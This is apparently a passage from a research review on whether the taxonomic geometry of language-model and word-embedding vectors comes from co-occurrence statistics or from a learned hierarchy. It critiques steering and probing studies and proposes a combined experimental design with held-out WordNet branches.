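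### The right angle from the kernel

The co-occurrence vectors that passed Park and colleagues' 70% test came from this fitted kernel. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angle between a parent's vector and the step to its child need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

Apart from two fitted constants, the kernel's only input is distance in WordNet. Its success cannot show that text contains a taxonomy, because WordNet already supplies one. It does show that any vectors whose similarities decline with distance along a tree should pass the right-angle test, at least if the tree is reasonably regular.

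A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* each have several hundred hyponyms, such as species names. We estimate the *animal* vector by averaging the vectors for 100 kinds of bird and 100 kinds of fish, and the *bird* vector by averaging those for 100 other kinds of bird. Two kinds of bird are two edges apart in the tree, a bird and a fish are four, and a bird and a flower are six. In a tree this regular, a word on the *bird* list is on average as similar to the words on the *animal* list as those words are to one another, excluding each word's similarity to itself. The *animal* vector therefore has nearly the same dot product with the *bird* vector as with itself.

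With the fitted values of f, the cosine between the *animal* vector and the step to *bird* is −0.09. With 1,000 words for each species group instead of 100, it is −0.01. Replacing *animal* with *plant* as the parent gives a cosine of −0.59. The kernel passes a test that does not depend on nested word lists, and it correctly fails when the parent is wrong.

The kernel also passes the test with an invented parent, as flat categories do. If a parent containing 100 birds and 100 flowers replaces *animal*, the cosine is again −0.09, although the kernel puts birds and flowers in different branches.

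The angle is close to 90 degrees only because of averaging over many words. If the parent vector is the vector for the single word *animal* and the child vector is the one for *bird*, the cosine is −0.60.

The kernel explains the right angle more simply than Park and colleagues' argument about what a concept vector should do, so we cannot use the right angle alone to choose between the two explanations. Nava and Wyart report the test for Gemma and for the kernel vectors, but not for the vectors they computed from Wikipedia counts. Testing the Wikipedia vectors would be more informative, because real counts need not follow the tree.

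### Trees, rings and analogies

The idea that statistics alone can produce a taxonomy's geometry predates large language models. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a simple network that learns the properties of things, for example that a canary can fly. They generated the properties by passing them down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, so items with a more recent common ancestor shared more properties. The network's main internal directions separated animals from plants, birds from fish, and flowers from trees.

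Saxe and colleagues also derived the order of learning. Learning a distinction takes time proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, where the strength s measures how much of the data the distinction explains. A distinction with twice the strength therefore takes roughly half the time, and broad distinctions are learned first. This order requires at least two layers of weights, because a single layer learns all distinctions at about the same time. The order of strengths can also reverse if items in neighbouring categories are negatively related, although this cannot happen in Nava and Wyart's trees because their words include category names such as *animal*.

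The main difference is the data. Saxe and colleagues built a hierarchy into their table of items and properties. Nava and Wyart had to find out whether ordinary text has similar statistics, so their measurement of how co-occurrence declines in Wikipedia is especially important.

Saxe and colleagues showed that the same mathematics produces other shapes. If items form a ring, the main directions are waves around the ring. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found this pattern in text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so the leading eigenvectors of M* place the months in a circle. Years form a curved line, and places form a rough map. They found similar shapes in word embeddings and language models. They listed hierarchy as unexplained, and Nava, who worked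 on both papers, then applied the method to trees.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues helps clarify what "co-occurrence" means in these theories. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from M*, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order after they excluded the ambiguous *May*, because the months' co-occurrences with other words preserved the order. For example, *ski* appears more often near *December* than near *August*. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words, which have no season, did not restore it.

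*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar result for analogies. The relation "king − man + woman ≈ queen" still holds when researchers remove every co-occurrence of the word pairs involved, such as *king* with *queen*. In the paper's model, this happens because attributes such as gender affect the co-occurrences of many words.

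These results suggest that *bird* and *fish* could have similar vectors even if they never appeared together, as long as both appeared near words such as *egg* and *species*. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent experiment for a taxonomy. It would involve deleting all co-occurrences between hypernyms and hyponyms, or among all the words in a sampled tree, and then looking for the coarse-to-fine splits. If the splits survived, a low co-occurrence count for a particular pair would not be evidence against the statistical account.

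All the exact results concern word embeddings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) moves closer to language models by analysing a simplified form of next-token training, in which concepts again emerge as the principal components of training-data statistics. Nava and Wyart describe extending such analysis to the training of full language models as an open challenge.

Co-occurrence statistics also don't capture the effect of context. Nava and Wyart removed ambiguous words from their test set, but a language model can use the rest of a sentence to choose between senses. In Karkada and colleagues' example, a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from one layer to the next, a change that a single table of word pairs cannot reproduce.

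### Static embeddings against language models

If pairwise statistics account for most taxonomic geometry, older static embeddings should do nearly as well as language models on the same measure. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*. They trained a small neural network to judge whether one WordNet concept is a direct or indirect hypernym of another, using vectors from two static embeddings and seven families of models that read words in context. No concept or word occurred in both the training and test sets, and they balanced how often each concept appeared as a hypernym and as a hyponym. The network was right about 50% of the time with random vectors, so it could not succeed by memorising words.

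They then used the classifier's judgements to rebuild a tree of 46 unseen concepts, and counted the edits needed to turn it into WordNet's tree. The table shows the range of F1 scores across model sizes and layer choices, and the edit distance for the largest version of each model.

| Vectors | F1 score | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.768 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.788 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.786–0.803 | 55 |
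| T5 | 0.815–0.833 | 56 |
| BERT | 0.818–0.824 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 0.822–0.839 | 55 |

With equal numbers of true and false pairs, a classifier that labeled every pair true would have an F1 score of 0.67. GloVe closes about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the best score in the table. It scores about the same as GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next token, as current models are. The margins of error are about 0.01, so BERT and RoBERTa's lead is probably real, but GPT-2's lead over GloVe may not be. All the rebuilt trees were poor, with more than one edit per concept.

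The comparison favours the contextual models in some ways. They read each word in a sentence, whereas a static embedding has one vector for all of a word's senses. The sentences came from WordNet's definitions, which may indicate that a word is a general term. For example, a sentence chosen for *dog* might be the definition of *poodle*, which is likely to call it a kind of dog. In some tests, the classifier also received the hidden states of every layer, up to 78,400 numbers per word against 300 for word2vec. But using only the best layer made little difference, so the extra numbers do not explain the gap.

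More recently, Cao and colleagues found a larger difference, with LLaMA-3.1-8B beating its random-vector baseline on hypernymy by three times as much as fastText did. Their probe had to distinguish six relations and get the direction right, whereas Aspillaga and colleagues' probe mostly had to separate related concepts from ones in unrelated parts of WordNet. Static vectors seem better at finding words of a similar kind than at identifying exactly how they are related, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

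*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison outside taxonomy. Static embeddings reproduced much of the evidence that language models represent place, time, pain and emotion. Language models did better on several tasks, mainly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century, not because they ordered them more accurately within those groups. Much of the remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which remove that ambiguity, matched Pythia-2.8B on the coordinates of places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

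For taxonomic work, this suggests a baseline with one static vector per WordNet sense, so that *cat* the animal and *cat* the whip have different vectors. Without this baseline, a language model's lead may reflect better recognition of senses rather than a better arrangement of kinds. But putting items in the right group is a large part of taxonomy, so an advantage like identifying the right country, which matters little on a map, could matter a good deal in a tree.

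Static comparisons also don't capture what a model can do with a sentence. Sakata and colleagues derive their linear maps from the model's computation as it processes a phrase such as "Tokyo is part of", and test them on branches left out of training. For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a simple average of the child vectors under each parent. Adding the directions produced by the maps changed the model's preferred parent in 56% of cases, while random directions of the same size almost never did.

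Sakata and colleagues did not run a static baseline, and Nava and Wyart point out that linear maps from hyponyms to hypernyms also work in skip-gram vectors. Word statistics might produce errors like one of those listed, where the method correctly placed *dolphin* among the cetaceans but then put it under *fish* instead of *mammal*. A researcher could test how much the sentence contributes by fitting a map from child to parent in static vectors for the same names and scoring it on the same unseen branches.

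## Evidence that could tell a learned taxonomy from word statistics

Everything a language model has learned about kinds comes from text, so even a perfect taxonomy would be a product of word statistics in a broad sense. Experiments can address two narrower questions. The first is whether vectors computed only from pairwise co-occurrence counts in the same text would have the same geometry. The second is whether the model's answer to a question about birds, for example, depends on that geometry in the way a taxonomy requires.

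### Origin and use

A direction that separates animals from plants could come entirely from co-occurrence and still be what the model uses to infer that a robin has a heart. Co-occurrence is therefore a confound for the claim that training produced a special mechanism for hierarchy, but not for the claim that the model represents a taxonomy, since the model may have learned the taxonomy from co-occurrence. Nested word lists and distance concentration are more damaging because they can produce the reported pattern even when the vectors contain no taxonomy.

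Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This is true by construction for vectors computed directly from counts, but for Gemma it goes beyond their evidence. Gemma learned to predict the next token, and a geometry that lets it raise the scores of all animal words together helps with that task, so function and co-occurrence could both have favoured the same geometry.

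Park and colleagues start from what a concept vector should do. The angles they report show that Gemma's layout would suit that function, but not that Gemma relies on the layout.

The geometry can also stay much the same while a model gets better at using what it knows. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with versions trained further on images and text. The further training helped the models apply taxonomic knowledge, but the similarities among concept vectors, measured with the method of Park and colleagues, remained highly correlated between the two versions. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere in the model.

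Using vectors as a taxonomy also differs from using them as a measure of similarity. Inclusion runs one way. Whatever is true of all birds is true of robins, but not the reverse. It also forms chains, so robins inherit the properties of all animals by being birds. Similarity is the same in both directions and need not form chains. In a strict taxonomy, membership has no degrees, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. But people don't reason this strictly. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, they extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Graded answers from a model are therefore compatible with a taxonomy like the one people use.

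### An intervention that repeats the measurement

The natural way to test whether a model uses a vector is to change it and see whether the output changes. Park and colleagues add a parent direction to the final hidden state, but this is not such a test, because the effect is a dot product of vectors they had already measured and can be calculated without running the model. If v is the added direction and g₁ and g₀ are the whitened unembedding vectors of two tokens, the log-odds between the tokens change by v · (g₁ − g₀) in every context. Suppose v is (1, 0), the vector for *dog* is (3, 1) and the vector for *fern* is (−2, 4). The log-odds of *dog* over *fern* then rise by 5 after both "I walked the" and "I watered the".

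The other pairs that Park and colleagues tried show the same pattern as *plant* and *animal*: the log-odds change a lot between parent categories and little between their children. Moving from *fluid* to *solid* raises the log-odds of solids over fluids by 9.8 on average, but changes the log-odds between foods and crystals, both solids, by 0.4. Moving from *scientist* to *contestant* changes the log-odds between the parents by 14.4 and between two kinds of contestant by −0.2. These figures confirm that the direction would work for steering, but they provide almost no further evidence about whether the model itself ever moves its hidden states that way.

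### Steering a name in the middle of a prompt

In a more demanding intervention, Sakata and colleagues edit the hidden state at the last token of the child's name, for example "Paris", and check the model's answer several tokens later. The edit can affect the answer only through the model's further processing. Editing layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B gave a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.56 for all 32 layers. Editing only layers 21 to 30 gave 0.002, so the effect is not a dot product with the output vectors.

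The study covers four models and five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. Only some of the relations in these domains are strictly hypernymy, since Tokyo is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Sakata and colleagues kept the relations that each model got right in a multiple-choice question. They fitted each linear map on eight examples and tested it on held-out branches. Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction in the space of the children's hidden states. The predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. The study also uses these directions for steering.

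| Model | Correct parent found | Same, with shuffled parent labels | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.018 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.35 |

The held-out branches rule out a map that has memorised its training pairs. However, the test still uses some information about those branches, because the direction for a held-out parent such as *Japan* comes from examples labelled with that parent.

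The shuffled labels are a weaker control than the gap in the table suggests. They were meant to rule out a method that only distinguishes levels, but Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on correct pairs and shuffled the labels only at the test, giving every child a parent other than its own. Any prediction that was right before the shuffle is then wrong, so a method with an accuracy of 0.75 cannot score above 0.25. Refitting the maps on a false hierarchy would show how much accuracy the fitting procedure can produce by itself.

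Random directions of the same length succeeded in only 0.14% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, so the size of the push alone does not explain the changed answers.

None of these controls matches co-occurrence. "Paris" presumably appears near "France" far more often than near "Germany". A rule that picks the candidate parent with the highest PMI with the child's name involves no memorisation, so its score would not drop on held-out branches, and it would also collapse under shuffled labels. A direction that meant "appears near France" could likewise steer much better than a random one. Sakata and colleagues found that edits succeeded somewhat more often for popular names, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.22 between success and Wikipedia page views. They connect this with earlier work in which co-occurrence in the training text predicted how well a linear map captured a relation. Their correlations are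 weak, and page views are a poor substitute for counts of how often two names appear together.

Two groups of results are much weaker than the rest. For research topics, the maps found the right parent in 53% to 69% of cases, on items that all four models had answered correctly, but steering succeeded in only 12% to 19%. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent in 80% of cases and steering succeeded in 12%. Sakata and colleagues interpret this gap as the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses.

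The prompt may partly explain failures to steer. When plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" replaced the multiple-choice format, average steering success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to 0.80. A failure to steer is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a relation.

The measure of success is also lenient, because the new parent only has to become more likely than the old one. In a separate test, the new parent became the top choice in 31% to 38% of cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, an edit meant to move items from one parent to another also turned 21% of previously correct answers about items under a third parent into wrong ones.

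A map fitted on one domain often found parents in another, but its steering directions worked poorly there. If the models had a single general operation for moving from a thing to its kind, directions from one domain should have worked in the others.

### Does a new parent bring new ancestors?

A taxonomy implies more than a link between child and parent. If Tokyo were in France, it would also be in Western Europe and in Europe. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked separately about each higher level. In some edits all three levels should change, as when France replaces Japan. In others only the country should change, as when China replaces Japan and Tokyo stays in Eastern Asia. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the edits had the right effect in these proportions:

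| Level asked about | All three levels should change | Only the country should change |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.30 changed | 0.42 changed |
| Region | 0.56 changed | 0.85 kept |
| Continent | 0.63 changed | 0.85 kept |

In one successful case, an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made Northern Africa more likely than Western Asia, and Africa more likely than Asia. Two simpler ways of finding directions produced far fewer of the required changes, at most 0.37 of them for the continent. Across all domains, the method produced 0.30 to 0.45 of the required changes, depending on the model. In 83% of the failures in Llama 3.1 8B, the original answer was still the model's top choice.

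These results show that the directions have wider effects that fit the hierarchy. But in the left column, the continent changes about twice as often as the country. If the model derived the continent from the edited country, the continent should change at most about as often as the country. Nested clusters explain the pattern better. The difference between French and Japanese cities includes a general difference between European and Asian cities, so the edit can move Tokyo into the European cluster without moving it as far as the French one. An edit in a space that encoded only similarities would do the same.

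An edit can separate the two explanations only if the new parent's closest associates differ from its ancestors. Suppose a researcher edits *shark* so that its direct parent becomes *cetacean*, the group of whales and dolphins, and then asks for its class. A taxonomy predicts *mammal*, while similarity predicts that the answer will hardly move from *fish*, because sharks and whales already appear in similar contexts.

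*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different kind of nesting, in the features that mattered for Gemma 2 2B's answers about 26 animals. The features used to identify an animal's class were generally among those used for its order, which were generally among those used for its family. Clustering the animals by shared features gave a tree that was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes at lower ranks. The result was left out of the main paper because the model made errors on the task and steering worked poorly. Questions about lower ranks may also need more features whether or not the model stores a tree.

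### Where kind and company diverge

Most words co-occur with others of the same category, so a learned taxonomy and word statistics often predict the same result. The exceptions are the informative cases. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) distinguishes taxonomic relations, between things of one category with common features and functions (*dog* and *cat*), from thematic relations, between things that play complementary roles in an event (*dog* and *bone*).

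*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tests the distinction in small language models. The vector for *dog* should be closer to the vector for another animal than to the vector for *bone*, and chance accuracy is 50%.

Passing this test rules out direct co-occurrence as the only source of similarity, but not word statistics in general. Suppose *dog* and *cat* each appear near *pet* and *vet* but never near each other, while *bone* appears near *dog* and *marrow*. Counting over the contexts *pet*, *vet* and *marrow* gives the vector (1, 1, 0) for both animals and (0, 0, 1) for *bone*. The vector for *dog* is then identical to that for *cat* and perpendicular to that for *bone*, even though *dog* appears near *bone* and never near *cat*. A static embedding can pass the test for the same reason, so the test should include one as a baseline.

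Dolphins are a harder case because they share many contexts with fish. That may be why the maps of Sakata and colleagues went from *cetacean* to *fish*, but the method also seems to treat each step independently. For Leping, a Chinese city, it returned India and then Eastern Asia, which is correct for Leping but does not contain India. An inconsistent chain may therefore come from how the method reads each level rather than from a contradiction in the model. The data include only relations that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, so the model could presumably identify cetaceans as mammals.

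The dolphin example also shows that pairwise counts ignore negation. The sentence "A dolphin is a mammal, not a fish" adds one co-occurrence of *dolphin* with *mammal* and one with *fish*. A table of counts treats the two alike, but a model trained on the full sentence can learn that a dolphin is a mammal and not a fish. If co-occurrence alone determines the geometry, *dolphin* should move towards *fish* at least as fast as towards *mammal* as such sentences accumulate. Sentences of this form would make a good test set, but one error by one method is not evidence for either account.

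### A direct test of kinship against similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, crossed category membership with similarity on a larger scale. They gave a model the premise that a category, such as birds, was "daxable" and tested whether it would extend the property to something else. The word is invented, so the model had learned no facts about it. They used 2,016 true pairs of category and member and as many false pairs, half of them chosen for high similarity. By human judgments, a bee (0.92) was more similar to *bird* than a penguin was (0.82). By a distributional measure, based on vectors learned from text, a headlight (0.82) was more similar to *vehicle* than a hot-air balloon was (0.59).

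The four models gave the taxonomically correct answer for 79% to 90% of pairs. They mostly extended the property to true members even when similarity was low, and seldom to similar things of another kind, though Llama 3 8B was an exception for human-judged similarity. Similarity still affected how strongly the models preferred "yes", with a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 for the distributional measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for human judgments.

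Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes the judgment "B is a kind of A". Their method learns a rotation of the hidden state, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one prompt into another, and checks whether the answer changes as it should under a taxonomy. They trained it on balanced data and tested it again on pairs where kind and similarity conflict, such as *bird* with *bee*. The table gives the best accuracy for each model.

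| Model | Distributional similarity: balanced / conflicting | Human-judged similarity: balanced / conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.67 |

If the coordinates encoded only similarity and the cut-off were at the median, accuracy on conflicting pairs would be close to zero, whereas it would not fall at all if they encoded only kind. For distributional similarity, accuracy falls by three to five points, which is much nearer to the result expected if the coordinates encoded only kind. For human-judged similarity, it falls by 17 or 18 points.

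Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models entangle taxonomy and similarity, but the entanglement is mostly with the similarity people perceive between objects. The distributional measure is closer to a measure of the contexts in which a word appears, and when it conflicts with taxonomy, the effect of taxonomy largely persists. This is the best available evidence that language models use more than overall distributional similarity when they reason about kinds.

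The distributional measure comes from another language model's vectors, so it may already contain some taxonomy, and nobody has repeated the test with plain co-occurrence counts. The questions also test only inferences from a category to its members, so the data can't show whether the model would conclude just as readily that all birds are daxable because robins are, which would mean it was relying on closeness.

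### A new word whose kind the prompt states once

An invented word has no history of co-occurrence. *COMPS* (2022) uses this to control for associations between particular words and properties. Its prompts state that a wug is some familiar animal, then test whether the model assigns a higher probability to "a wug can fly" when that animal can fly than when it can't. A learned taxonomy predicts that the wug will inherit all the properties of its kind, while fixed word vectors give no prediction because they don't include one for *wug*.

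If a prompt introduces a wug as a robin, the model can still connect *robin* with *fly* and ignore the wug. *COMPS* therefore includes a version with two invented words for different kinds, so the model has to match each word to its kind. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), which tests what models infer from connecting words such as "because", also uses pairs of invented words, partly to stop a model from relying on co-occurrence with the only new word in the prompt.

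Even with two new words, a model could follow a rule that assigns each one the nearest familiar noun. That rule would fail on a sentence such as "A wug, unlike a dax, is a whale", because *dax* is closer to *whale* than *wug* is.

Images are another way to give a model unfamiliar inputs. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), the image encoder was not trained on text, so any knowledge of hypernyms comes from the language model. When the researchers paired images with concepts in a way that clashed with both models' organisation, generalisation to hypernyms dropped severely. If the model relied only on a stored list of "is a kind of" links, it should still generalise as long as it could name each image. The drop suggests that generalisation depends partly on resemblance among the members of a category.

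### A taxonomy planted in the training text

With real words, a researcher can only estimate which statistics a model has seen. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) controlled the statistics by inventing eight entities and arranging them in a binary tree. Each of the tree's seven branching points gave two invented properties to everything below it. They turned these facts into ordinary sentences, which made up about 2% to 4% of the text used to continue training Pythia and OLMo 2 models. These sentences contained no category names and no statements that one thing was a kind of another.

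Each entity has six of these shared properties. It has all six in common with its sibling, four with each of its two cousins and two with each of the other four entities. The cosines between their property lists are therefore 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and counting common properties is enough to recover the tree. But siblings did not appear together more often than other pairs, because each training sequence covered all eight entities in random order, so they were linked only by the properties they both appeared with.

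After training, hierarchical clustering of the hidden states recovered the tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M, but it did not do so before training. A transformer can therefore acquire tree-shaped geometry from shared contexts even when related words have no special tendency to co-occur. This agrees with the deletion experiment on month names.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the model used the taxonomy to make inferences. They taught it a new property for one entity only and measured the probability it assigned to that property for the entity's sibling. For comparison, they measured the probability it assigned to properties it had learned only for more distant entities. The sibling's score was clearly higher, but the difference vanished when they removed the shared properties from the training text. The statistics that shaped the vectors therefore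 also shaped the model's inferences, as we should expect if a taxonomy learned from word statistics can still guide inference. The evidence linking the vectors to the inferences is indirect, because they did not edit the vectors to see whether the inferences changed.

Model size also affects how researchers should design such tests. With the same amount of data, larger models generalised less along the tree, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion). Larger models also memorised the facts faster, so a model's ability to recall that a robin is a bird is weak evidence of how it will extend a new fact.

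In the other result, models that had learned one grouping in training switched to a different one after the prompt had repeated the new grouping enough times. A fixed table of training counts cannot explain the switch, although co-occurrence within the prompt could.

The planted tree doesn't separate a taxonomy from graded similarity, because siblings are also the most similar entities. It also has no category names, so it can't test whether inclusion runs in only one direction. A researcher could address the first problem by giving two entities from different branches many incidental properties in common, so that similarity conflicts with category membership, and the second by naming each category and controlling how often each name appears.

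### A combined test

No study so far combines controls for memorisation, frequency and co-occurrence with a test of use. The following design would do so with existing tools. It needs a model with public training text, such as Pythia or OLMo 2, so that frequency and co-occurrence can be counted in the text the model learned from.

1. Choose a dozen WordNet branches and hold out each in turn, with all its words. Fit the maps from child to parent on the other branches only.
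2. For each true pair in the held-out branch, find a false pair whose words are equally common, co-occur equally often relative to chance, and have equally similar count vectors. *Poodle* and *dog* might have *poodle* and some grooming term as their match.
3. Build co-occurrence vectors from the training text, with one vector per word sense and the same number of dimensions as the model. Fit the same maps to them.
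4. Train a linear regression to predict the model's hidden state for a word from its co-occurrence vector, again without the held-out branch. The average predicted state of the words under a parent gives a count-based direction for that parent. The average of what the regression misses gives a remainder direction.
5. Edit the hidden state of a child's name along each direction, scaled to the same length, and ask about its parent, its higher ancestors and an invented property.

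The third and fourth steps address origin. The accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | Pairwise counts are enough | The model adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Finding parents in held-out branches | Model and co-occurrence vectors do about equally well | Model does better |
| Steering along the count-based direction | As effective as the full direction | Less effective than the full direction |
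| Steering along the remainder | No better than a random direction | Changes answers about kinds |
| Hidden state of *wug* in "A wug, unlike a dax, is a whale" | No closer to *whale* than that of *dax* | Closer to *whale* than that of *dax* |

The edits and the invented property address use:

| Measurement | Geometry not used | Used as similarity | Used as a taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after steering a word to a new parent | Changes no more than with a random direction | Changes | Changes |
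| Invented property of the new parent | Does not spread to the word | Spreads to the word, and equally from the word to the parent | Spreads to the word much more than from the word to the parent |
| Invented property of an equally similar word of another kind | Does not spread | Spreads | Hardly spreads |
| Class of *shark* after steering towards *cetacean* | Fish | Fish | Mammal |

Any result in one table can occur with any result in another, so pairwise counts could be enough to produce the geometry even if the model uses it as a taxonomy. The only difficult combination is a geometry that the model doesn't use at all. Steering along either direction would then have no effect, and the evidence on origin would have to come from the held-out parents and the new words.

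The results of Rodriguez and colleagues make it more likely that models use the geometry as a taxonomy than purely as a measure of similarity, though similarity still has some influence. The origin of the geometry is less certain. The direction derived from word counts will probably account for much of the steering effect, since static embeddings already perform nearly as well as some language models on hypernymy. The remainder is most likely to matter for words like *dolphin*, which sentences identify as a mammal but which appears near words associated with fish.

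Researchers should treat the branch, not the word pair, as the unit of evidence, because pairs within a branch share many of the same words. With twelve branches, the model would have to outperform the co-occurrence vectors on at least ten of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test.
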